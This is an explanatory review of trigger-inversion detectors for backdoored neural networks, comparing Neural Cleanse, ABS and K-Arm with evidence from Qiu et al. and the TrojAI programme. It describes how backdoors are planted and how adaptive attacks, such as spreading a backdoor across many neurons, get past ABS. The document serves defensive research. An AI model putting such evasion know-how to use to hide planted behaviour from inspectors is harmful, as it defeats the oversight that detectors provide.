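# How task, architecture and dataset affect trigger-inversion backdoor detectors

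## How trigger inversion decides that a model has a backdoor

Trigger inversion is a method for checking whether a trained neural network contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular phrase in a text. The inspector doesn't know the trigger, so the method works backwards from the network's possible outputs. For each one, an optimisation procedure searches for a small change that produces that output when applied to almost any input. If one output requires a far smaller change than the others, the detector reports a backdoor.

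Researchers disagree about how much a trigger-inversion detector's result depends on the network's task, architecture and training data. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that Neural Cleanse, an influential detector, cannot work on two-class tasks and mostly fails on very deep networks, even when the trigger is small and plain. The US programme TrojAI tested detectors on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds. We need to know what trigger inversion measures to see how both assessments can be reasonable.

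### A backdoored classifier and its inspector

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a network to recognise traffic signs using GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign. They picked one sign at random as the target class, the output that the backdoor forces. They then stamped a white 4×4-pixel square into the bottom right corner of some of the 32×32-pixel training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. Across their experiments, the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the false label, was between 10 and 20 per cent.

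The backdoored network classified 96.51 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, against 96.83 per cent for an equivalent network without the backdoor, so the difference is too small for an accuracy test to reveal the backdoor. With the white square in the corner, the backdoored network assigned 97.40 per cent of images to the target class; this share is the attack success rate. Wang's *Neural Clense*, the slides of a talk on the same work, illustrates the effect with stop, yield and do-not-enter signs, all of which the network labels "speed limit" once they carry the trigger.

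The person who has to vet such a network usually did not train it. As Reese and colleagues explain, organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, or adapt somebody else's foundation model, and often cannot see the training data. The inspector has the network with all its weights, some computing power, and a modest supply of clean, correctly labelled inputs, but does not know whether there is a backdoor, or what its trigger and target class would be. Trying patches at random is hopeless, since a trigger can have any shape, colour and position. But the inspector can use the weights to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would shift the output, which turns the search into an optimisation problem.

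### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Wang and colleagues start from a simple thought. To make a clean network read every sign as "speed limit", one would have to paint over a good part of every picture. In the backdoored network a white square is enough. So the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class cannot be larger than the planted trigger. If δ(t) stands for the smallest change that sends the inputs of all other classes to class t, and |T| for the size of a trigger planted for t, then

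δ(t) ≤ |T|, and |T| is much smaller than δ(i) for every other class i.

The first half follows from the definition of a backdoor, provided the trigger works on nearly every input. The second half is an assumption about attackers and images that may not hold, and most of the problems with these detectors stem from it.

The search needs a way to describe any possible patch. Neural Cleanse uses two arrays of numbers, a mask m and a pattern d, and builds the stamped image pixel by pixel:

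x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

The pattern holds colours, and the mask holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much of the pattern to mix in. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and at 0.5 the two mix equally. The mask for a real patch, such as the white square, needs only zeros and ones. The detector allows fractions because gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can only adjust quantities that change smoothly.

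For a candidate target class t, the procedure then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives class t a low probability. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, known as the L1 norm; it penalises large patches. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. With λ too low the result is a big smear that works on everything, and with λ too high it is a tiny speck that works on nothing. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the run so that the pattern still flips more than 99 per cent of the clean images. This matters for the comparison that follows, because the patches for different classes all have to do about the same job and their sizes can stand side by side.

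The inspector runs the search once per class, each time assuming that class is the target. For the traffic-sign network, this takes 43 runs, each producing a mask and a trigger norm, which is the size |m| of the inverted trigger. The planted square has a norm of 16 (4×4 pixels at full strength), and the search recovered a mask with a norm of 14.71.

The running time of trigger inversion grows with the number of classes. For a face-recognition network that identifies 1,283 people, it took about 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the initial search early, then running the full search only on the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which were added to estimate typical trigger norms.

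### From a list of norms to a verdict

The last step asks whether the smallest norm is abnormally small, and the anomaly index answers it. In the single formula that Qiu and colleagues give,

anomaly index = |min − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where min and median refer to the trigger norms of all classes. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a norm from the median: take the distance of each norm from the median, then take the median of those distances. The factor 1.4826 rescales it so that, for values on a bell curve, it equals the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2 and names the class with the outlying norm as the target.

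Suppose a ten-class network yields the norms 12, 48, 50, 52, 55, 57, 60, 61, 64 and 70. Their median is 56. The distances from it are 44, 8, 6, 4, 1, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 14, and their median is 5.5. The smallest norm is 44 below the median, so its index is 44 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or 5.4, and the detector reports a backdoor in the first class. If that class's norm had been 46, its index would have been 1.2 and the detector would not have reported a backdoor. With the other nine norms unchanged, the detector flags the first class only if its norm is below about 40.

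The score uses the median and MAD because an outlier inflates the standard deviation, which makes the outlier look less extreme. With the mean and standard deviation, the same ten norms would give a score of only about 2.6.

Wang and colleagues read an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95 per cent that the class is an outlier. That figure applies to a single value drawn from a normal distribution, but the detector picks out the smallest of many. If the norms of a clean ten-class network were normally distributed, the smallest would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about one time in five. With 43 classes, this would happen more than half the time. Real norms evidently produce fewer extreme low values, since the clean version of the network with 1,283 faces stayed below 2. Still, the 95 per cent is not a measured error rate, and the threshold of 2 is best treated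 as a rule of thumb that needs testing on actual models.

In the first trial, Wang and colleagues examined only six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for all the backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones.

| Network | Layers | Classes | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4 | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
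| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 8 | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 8 | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 16 | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 16 | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 16 | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

The inverted trigger is always smaller than the planted one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network not learning the patch's exact shape and colour during training, and to the size penalty, which removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the last two networks, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the search found a patch in a different place that looked nothing like the original and was roughly eleven and six times smaller. Detection therefore needs only a patch that works and is small enough, even if it doesn't resemble the attacker's pattern.

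No network in this trial had more than 16 layers or fewer than ten classes.

### Two other ways to search

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a backdoor must affect some of a network's inner neurons, the units whose activations carry information from layer to layer. Their detector, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), runs the network on a clean image and varies one neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed. A neuron is suspicious if, at some activation level, it raises the score of the same class far above the others for every available image. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS then inverts a trigger by searching for a small patch that strongly activates that neuron while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible.

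ABS also bases its verdict on a different quantity, the share of held-out clean inputs that its patch sends to the suspected class. It builds the patch from 30 per cent of its clean inputs and tests it on the rest. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code reports a backdoor when this share exceeds 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and found that one image per class was enough. The share ranged from 77 to 100 per cent for the backdoored models, mostly near the top of that range, and reached at most 80 per cent for the clean ones. The two groups therefore overlapped slightly, and a fixed threshold of 88 per cent would have missed the backdoored model at 77 per cent.

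ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score, which its inventors acknowledge as a weakness. If the backdoor depends on many neurons acting together, the list of suspect neurons may not include the right one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a TrojAI model in which the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, while ABS examines only the top ten.

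Shen and colleagues kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but changed the order of the searches to reduce computation. Some backdoors affect only one victim class, the true class of the inputs that the trigger flips, and an inspector has to try every pair of victim and target classes to find them. A network with 23 classes therefore needs 23 searches for general backdoors and 506 for pairs. With the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the total is a million.

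K-Arm treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with limited coins chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible search is one "arm". A quick first pass discards arms whose target class never scores highly on clean images, which cut the arms for general backdoors on ImageNet from 1,000 to 20. K-Arm then runs two short rounds of optimisation on each remaining arm. After that, it usually continues with the arm whose patch is already small or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks an arm at random so that those with slow early progress can still be searched further. For pairs of classes, K-Arm also runs the search in the opposite direction, because a patch that is equally easy to find both ways probably reflects two similar-looking classes rather than a planted backdoor. The detector needs fewer than 20 clean images per class.

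K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest norm falls below a fixed threshold, whereas Neural Cleanse compares a network's classes with one another. The threshold is 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, and it may not suit a different family of models. Shen and colleagues studied thresholds between 100 and 500 on 40 reference models whose status they already knew.

On the public five-class training models from TrojAI's first round, K-Arm classified 90 per cent of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 72 per cent. In the next three rounds, the full version of K-Arm was 89 to 91 per cent accurate and took three to six minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse would have needed more than eight hours. K-Arm's developers ran this comparison, but results on TrojAI's hidden test sets support the figures for K-Arm.

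### Three assumptions

Neural Cleanse gives the right answer if the planted trigger is unusually small, the optimiser finds it, and the other classes supply a stable baseline.

A trigger counts as small only in comparison with the changes that the clean classes require. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic-sign network and could still detect it at 14×14 pixels, about 19 per cent of the image. Beyond that size, its norm could not be distinguished from those of the clean classes. The limit was 18 per cent of the image for digits and 39 per cent for the faces of 1,283 people. They attributed the difference to the number of classes, because forcing all inputs into one class takes a larger change when there are more classes to tell apart. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a 19-layer network, Neural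 Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4 per cent of the image, 40 per cent of those covering 6 per cent, and none of the larger ones. This result calls for some caution because they were promoting a rival method. Still, the two experiments differ in dataset, network and class count, and such a wide gap suggests that at least one of these matters a good deal.

The second assumption can fail even when the trigger is small. The inequality above concerns the smallest change that exists, but gradient descent may stop at a larger one that it cannot easily improve. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger, with "airplane" as the target class, and ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. In 60 per cent of the runs, the search found something close to the rectangle. In the other 40 per cent, it found a shape that probably represents a wing, which also makes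 the network answer "airplane" but is not much smaller than the patches for other classes, so the same model can pass or fail depending on the starting point. The number of clean images also matters. For triggers covering 6 per cent of the image on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was about 67 per cent with all 50,000 training images and 20 per cent with one image per class. Wang and colleagues used full training sets in their main experiments, which is more data than most inspectors have, but they got the same verdicts when they repeated the work with half of the test images.

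K-Arm reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds and tracked how the true target class ranked by patch size. After the first two rounds of optimisation, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60 to 70 per cent of the models. With more optimisation rounds, the figure rose to around 90 per cent and stayed there, so in about one backdoored model in ten the true target's patch never became the smallest.

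The baseline matters because the index divides by the spread of the norms, which comes from the clean classes and not the backdoor. If the suspicious norm in the worked example stays at 12 but the others are more widely spread, at 20, 30, 42, 55, 57, 72, 85, 95 and 110, the median is still 56, but the MAD rises to 27.5 and the index drops from 5.4 to 1.1. The detector then passes the model, although the trigger is as small as before. Conversely, a clean model can be flagged when its norms are close together. With norms of 50, 54, 55, 55, 56, 56, 57, 57, 58 and 58, the MAD is 1 and the index is 4.0, although the smallest norm is only 11 per cent below the median. With only two classes there is no baseline, and the index is the same for every model.

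One experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates this third assumption. They planted separate backdoors for more and more classes of the traffic-sign network. Once more than eight of the 43 classes had one, the index could no longer pick them out. The search still worked every time, and each backdoored class had a smaller norm than any clean class, so a person could have separated the two groups by looking at the list. The index failed because it compares each norm with the norms of all the classes, and too many of them were now small.

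K-Arm's fixed threshold removes this dependence, but it requires norms to be comparable across models. ABS mostly avoids using size and relies instead on its assumption about single neurons.

### Misses, false alarms and ROC-AUC

A detector can miss a backdoored model or raise a false alarm on a clean one. It misses a backdoor when the trigger is too large or the optimiser fails to find it. False alarms often come from natural triggers, which are small patterns that flip a clean model's output even though nobody planted them. An unsuitable baseline can cause either error.

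Lowering the detection threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. For example, if four backdoored models have anomaly indices of 5.4, 3.1, 1.8 and 1.5, and four clean ones have 1.9, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the usual threshold of 2 misses two backdoors and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 1.4 catches all four backdoors but flags one clean model. The better choice depends on how many backdoored models the inspector expects to meet and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. About half of the models in TrojAI's training sets had a backdoor, which is surely a far higher share than in a public repository. Where backdoors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate would make false alarms far outnumber correct detections.

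Researchers use ROC-AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 14 of the 16 backdoored-clean pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which compares a detector's stated probability of a backdoor with the truth and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often right but poorly calibrated, and that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, for instance by clipping them away from 0 and 1. TrojAI then made ROC-AUC its main measure.

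Published detection rates are also based on different definitions of success. Liu and colleagues counted a Neural Cleanse detection as correct only if the flagged classes included the true target. TrojAI scored a single probability for the whole model, so a detector could flag the wrong class and still be scored as correct. On the backdoored network with 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets, which counts as a success under both definitions.

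ROC-AUC is of limited use to someone judging a single model. Qiu and colleagues point out that computing it requires a collection of clean and backdoored models, while a verdict on one model requires a threshold. If a new architecture halved all eight indices in the example, the ranking and the ROC-AUC of 0.875 would not change, but at a threshold of 2 the detector would miss three of the four backdoors.

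## The case that detectors fail when the network or dataset changes

Neural Cleanse was designed to detect attacks in which a small, fixed patch sends inputs of every class to one target. A detector's threat model describes what the attacker does and what the inspector has to work with. Qiu and colleagues argue that a detector can fail on exactly the attack it is meant for, merely because the network or dataset differs from those its developers tried. If they are right, an inspector can't assume that a detector will work on every classifier with the kind of backdoor its threat model describes.

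Such a failure is hard to notice because the inspector usually has one suspect model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. A detector that misses a backdoor gives the same result as it would for a clean model.

### Failure without an evasive attacker

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design a backdoor to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Qiu and colleagues describe an attacker who trains the network so that its internal activations look alike for triggered and clean images. They point out that such an attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset or task.

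A "non-robust case" is a failure caused by a detector's sensitivity to the task, architecture or dataset, or to its own settings. Adaptive attacks need a skilled opponent, but anyone who plants an ordinary backdoor in a common deep network could produce a non-robust case by accident, without having heard of the detector. A non-robust case can also be a false alarm on a clean model, which involves no attacker.

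Qiu and colleagues looked for such cases in three influential detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, using the developers' published code. MNTD trains a separate classifier on the outputs of thousands of example models rather than inverting triggers, so its failures have little relevance here.

In one of their two cases against ABS, they fine-tuned clean networks on poisoned images while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. This spread the backdoor over many neurons, and ABS missed it. But the method directly exploits ABS's assumption about single neurons, so it is effectively an adaptive attack and provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary variation between models.

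### Neural Cleanse on deeper networks

For the depth experiment, Qiu and colleagues chose four standard image-recognition architectures: VGG19, ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152. VGG19 is far shallower than the other three and served as the comparison. They paired each architecture with two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight pairings, for a total of 16 models.

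The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner for CIFAR-10 and a white triangle in the bottom left for GTSRB. Each covered 3.5 per cent of the image, or about 36 of its 1,024 pixels. Triggers this small should have been easy to detect, since Neural Cleanse had caught much larger patches in its developers' traffic-sign tests. The backdoors had attack success rates between 99.35 and 99.88 per cent, and no backdoored network was more than 0.55 percentage points less accurate than its clean counterpart.

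The table gives the verdict of Neural Cleanse on each pair of models, at the usual threshold of 2.

| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10: clean / backdoored | GTSRB: clean / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 | passed / flagged | flagged / flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 | passed / passed | flagged / flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 | passed / passed | passed / passed |
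| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 | passed / passed | passed / passed |

Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of eight pairings of network and dataset, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It missed the backdoor in five others. In the remaining two, both on GTSRB, it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one.

The result looks slightly better when counted by model. Neural Cleanse classified nine of the 16 models correctly, compared with an average of eight for random guessing. It caught three of the eight backdoored models and raised false alarms on two of the eight clean ones.

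A different threshold would probably not have helped. The gap between the clean and backdoored networks' anomaly indices shrank as the networks got deeper, and the inverted patches looked less like the planted trigger and more like ordinary features of the target class. Parameter count doesn't explain the pattern, because it is similar for all four networks and lowest for the deepest.

Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoored ResNet101 on GTSRB, even though that network has 101 layers. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' claim, repeated in their conclusion, that a backdoored model with a deeper network is "always regarded as benign". If Neural Cleanse passed every deep network, an inspector could ignore a pass and still trust an alarm. The actual result is arguably worse, because Neural Cleanse also flagged the clean ResNet101, so the inspector can't trust either verdict.

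The false alarm for the 19-layer VGG19 on GTSRB may be the most informative entry, because the setup differs only modestly from ones where Neural Cleanse had already succeeded. Neural Cleanse had worked on the same traffic-sign dataset with an eight-layer network, and on face recognition with 16-layer networks.

### ABS scores on clean networks

Qiu and colleagues also recorded the highest ABS score for each of four clean networks. The score is the share of clean inputs that a patch sends to the suspected class. VGG16 scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on GTSRB, and ResNet18 scored 0.21 and 0.09 on the same datasets. All four scores are well below the cut-off of 0.88, so ABS did not wrongly flag any of these networks.

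ABS uses the same cut-off for networks with very different clean scores. To reach it, a backdoor would have to raise the score by 0.30 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.79 for ResNet18 on GTSRB. At a score of 0.6, ABS would judge both networks clean, even though that score is unremarkable for the first and about seven times the clean value for the second. Qiu and colleagues connect the lower scores with deeper networks, but ResNet18 has only two more layers than VGG16, so some other difference between the designs is a more likely cause.

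These scores alone don't show that ABS misses backdoors. If a planted trigger always pushed the score close to 1, a cut-off of 0.88 would work for all four networks. In line with this, Liu and colleagues reported that ABS detected more than 90 per cent of backdoors in most of their settings, which covered six datasets and included ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS missed ordinary backdoors in VGG16 and ResNet18, but only when they poisoned a smaller share of the training data, so the misses had a cause besides the network and dataset.

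### How much sixteen models can show

The obvious weakness of the depth experiment is its small size. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model per pairing and report no repeats. The search in Neural Cleanse depends on its random starting point, so any single entry in the table might change with a new run or a retrained network.

The entries are more convincing together than individually. In all six pairings with more than 100 layers, Neural Cleanse failed to separate the clean and backdoored models. If it normally separated half of such pairings, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of it failing on all six. So its weakness on these networks is probably real, although the six pairings share one trigger size, one target class and one copy of the code, and a problem with any of these could have affected them all. There are far too few data to explain smaller differences,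 such as why Neural Cleanse flagged ResNet101 on GTSRB but not Inceptionv4.

The evidence about datasets is weaker. The backdoors on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB differed in the shape and position of the patch, as well as in the images and the number of classes. The clean models contain no patch, so patch differences cannot affect their results. Neural Cleanse raised two false alarms on the four clean GTSRB networks and none on the four clean CIFAR-10 networks, but GTSRB's 43 classes also give more chances for one norm to be unusually low. The journal version of the study, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), does not include the dataset among its five possible causes of failure, which are two-class tasks, the poisoning rate, model complexity, having to judge a single model, and sensitivity to settings such as the length of training.

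Neural Cleanse and ABS both date from 2019, and their failures may not extend to later detectors. Qiu and colleagues themselves rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three because it works in common cases. Their evidence is a good reason not to rely on a detector's threat model alone, but it is far from enough to judge trigger inversion as a method.

### A newer test with repeats

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ran a test that addresses some of these objections. For each of three datasets, they trained ten clean models and ten for each kind of backdoor, then ran every detector five times per model with different random seeds. Each reported result is therefore based on 50 trials but only ten separately trained networks. They counted a backdoor as detected only if the detector also identified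 the correct target class.

The table shows their results for Neural Cleanse and PT-RED. PT-RED is a trigger-inversion detector that searches for a small pattern to add to the whole image instead of a patch to paste over it. The backdoor was an ordinary patch that works on inputs of every class. TinyImageNet here means 40 classes from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and clean network | Classes | Neural Cleanse: clean models passed | Neural Cleanse: backdoors detected | PT-RED: clean models passed | PT-RED: backdoors detected |
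|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 72% | 90% | 62% | 0% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 43 | 62% | 72% | 42% | 44% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 40 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse raised a false alarm in 90 per cent of trials on clean models, so its detection rate of 100 per cent is of little use to someone who only wants to know whether there is a backdoor. Yet it also identified the correct target among 40 classes in every trial. The search was evidently finding the trigger, and the fault lay in the final step, which flagged ordinary variation between the classes of a clean network as a backdoor.

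The misses are difficult to compare across datasets because the poisoning rate varied. To make detection hard, Yang and colleagues used the lowest rate that still gave an attack success rate of around 90 per cent. For the patch, this was 0.1 per cent of the training data on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but 1 per cent on TinyImageNet. The false alarms are easier to interpret because the poisoning rate cannot affect a clean model. Even so, the network, the dataset and the number of classes all change from one row to the next, as does the accuracy of the clean networks, which was 92 per cent on CIFAR-10, 95 per cent on GTSRB and 66 per cent on TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse also had only ten clean images per class, far fewer than in its developers' main experiments.

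Whether a dataset is hard seems to depend as much on the detector as on the dataset itself. PT-RED never raised a false alarm on TinyImageNet, where Neural Cleanse nearly always did, but it did worst on the clean traffic-sign networks.

Newer detectors had mixed results on clean models. MMBD, a 2024 method that Miller and Kesidis helped to develop, passed 86 per cent of them on CIFAR-10, 76 per cent on GTSRB and 78 per cent on TinyImageNet, more than Neural Cleanse on each dataset. UNICORN, a 2023 method meant to invert many kinds of trigger, did worse than Neural Cleanse, passing only 52 per cent of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 46 per cent on GTSRB. BTI-DBF, from 2024, reports a target class for every model, even a clean one, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold that allowed it to pass models. With the more sensitive of two settings, it passed none of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and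 GTSRB but 68 per cent on TinyImageNet. These results call for some caution because Yang and colleagues were comparing the detectors with their own improvement, though they also reported that their improved Neural Cleanse passed only 28 per cent of clean TinyImageNet models.

### What developers test on

Such failures can stay hidden if developers all test on similar networks and datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a "systematisation of knowledge" on how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, examined 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. The papers cover every kind of defence, including methods that filter training data or remove a backdoor, so only some of them concern detectors.

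More than 73 per cent of the defences, or about 134, were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes and very small images. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that these defences were evaluated "on" the two datasets, but in their conclusion they write "only on". The first wording is more plausible, because they also report that most defences were tested on three datasets. The full ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, appears in about 20 per cent of the papers. Most papers used one to three types of network, and the ResNet family was the most common choice. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

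Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing about 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Most of the defences try to block or remove backdoors, so a defence succeeded if it kept the attack success rate low without losing much accuracy. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which picks out clean data before training begins, succeeded on all four networks. It kept accuracy at roughly 66 to 80 per cent and attack success at 1 per cent or less. NAD, which retrains a finished network to remove a backdoor, was among the best methods on CIFAR-100 but cut average accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1 per cent.

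They ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this "may (and probably did)" make some look worse than they are. Default settings are still a fair test here, because someone inspecting a single unfamiliar model often has no good way to tune a detector. Across ten repeated runs on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of the methods, which is another reason not to rely on single runs.

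Their results for trigger inversion are much less dramatic. They poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, a 2024 detector. On average, the three worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks, a far smaller effect of architecture than Qiu and colleagues found. They detected ordinary patches across different networks but missed Narcissus, an attack that poisons training images without changing their labels. The dataset mattered in one basic way, as UNICORN could not process the greyscale digits of MNIST without modification.

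This part of the study covered only MNIST and CIFAR-100, so the collapse on ImageNet is not direct evidence about trigger inversion. A set of only poisoned models also cannot show false alarms, which were the main problem in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Their comparison has a similar gap, because UNICORN was too slow for them to run on even 40 classes of TinyImageNet.

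## The case that architecture and dataset matter little

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models and studied which properties of a model make detectors more likely to misjudge it. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors are "often insensitive to well-known model architectures and datasets". If that holds generally, an inspector with a good detector can mostly ignore a network's architecture and training data.

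The way TrojAI ran its tests makes the results unusually trustworthy. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on hidden models without an internet connection, so nobody on the team could look at a test model or adjust the detector by hand to suit it. Each team also entered its own detector rather than a rival's.

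Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for Purdue University in 11 rounds between June 2020 and February 2023, and the ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in all of them. Some of this consistency came from building separate detectors for images, text and object detection. But Purdue's scores in the four image rounds ranged only from 0.90 to 0.92, while three teams' trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same February 2021 models. The choice of detector evidently affected scores much more than the change from one image round to the next.

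### Imitating a detector with a decision tree

A detector can score well overall but poorly on one architecture. A gap in its accuracy between two architectures might have some other cause, though, because TrojAI's models differed in dozens of ways at once. Reese and colleagues began with simple plots comparing accuracy across architectures, then tried a method based on eigenvectors. That method needed two subjective cut-offs, and they couldn't reproduce its findings with their next approach. They eventually settled on decision trees.

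They first chose which detectors to analyse. To be included, a detector normally needed a cross-entropy below 0.5, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and verdicts on more than half of the round's models. A detector that always gives a 50 per cent probability of a backdoor has a cross-entropy of 0.69. They used only test results on models that the teams had not seen.

The February 2021 image round had 60 recorded model properties, from the network's architecture to the probability of simulated fog in its images. Reese and colleagues then removed those that never varied or largely duplicated others, which left about 30 to include.

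They then fitted a decision tree to each detector's results. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. For example, the questions might be whether the network is a ResNet and then whether training took more than ten epochs (passes over the training data), and the prediction might be that the detector will judge this model correctly. If a tree reproduces the detector's pattern of right and wrong verdicts, one can use it to see which properties matter.

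The last step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For one model, the Shapley value of property i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other n − 1 properties, and v(S) is the tree's average prediction for models that share the properties in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in this prediction from adding property i. The first bracket weights this change by the share of all orderings in which exactly the properties in S come before i.

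Two properties can be added in two orders. Suppose a tree predicts a correct verdict for 85 per cent of all models, 83 per cent of those with the same architecture as the model in question, 80 per cent of those with the same dataset, and 76 per cent of those with both. Adding the architecture lowers the prediction by 2 points if it comes first and by 4 points if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −3 points. The dataset's value, calculated the same way, is −6 points. The two values add up to the full 9-point drop from 85 to 76.

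Reese and colleagues averaged the absolute values over all the models and treated the result as a shift in the detector's accuracy. A shift of 3 per cent for architecture means that architecture raises or lowers the predicted chance of a correct verdict by an average of 3 percentage points. They regarded a detector as insensitive to a property if the shift was 2 per cent or less.

### Small shifts in seven rounds

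The February 2021 round provides the most precise figures. Fourteen detectors met the thresholds, all from two teams, one involving Purdue and the other led by the research institute SRI International. On 288 hidden models, architecture shifted the detectors' accuracy by 0.54 per cent and the background image dataset shifted it by 0.89 per cent. The share of training examples that carried the trigger shifted it by 8.4 per cent, about 15 times as much as architecture.

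The table lists this round and six later ones in which Reese and colleagues found a shift of at most 2 per cent for architecture, dataset or both. The fifth column counts the detectors from teams that Reese and colleagues list with a trigger-inversion result in that round. This count is only a rough guide to the use of trigger inversion, since a team could submit several kinds of detector.

| Round | Task | Hidden models | Detectors analysed | From teams with a trigger-inversion result | Architecture | Dataset |
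|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 14 | 14 | 0.54% | 0.89% |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of texts | 504 | 8 | 3 | ≤ 2% | ≤ 2% |
| May 2021 | Finding names in texts | 384 | 16 | 2 | no finding | ≤ 2% |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 360 | 11 | 9 | ≤ 2% | ≤ 2% |
| January 2022 | All three text tasks | 420 | 25 | 14 | ≤ 2% | ≤ 2% |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 70 | 7 | ≤ 2% | only one dataset |
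| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 10 | 10 | ≤ 2% | ≤ 2% |

Both shifts were small in five of the seven rounds, which cover three broad kinds of task. Such a consistent result is hard to dismiss as luck. The rounds are also a much broader test than the 16 models on which Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse.

The conclusion needs the word "often", because architecture did affect accuracy in some other rounds. In the text rounds, "architecture" also seems to exclude the part of the network that turns text into numbers for the classifier. Reese and colleagues found no sensitivity to architecture in April 2021, but they separately found a shift of 4 per cent depending on whether that part was DistilBERT, a small language model.

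### Detectors that never entered the analysis

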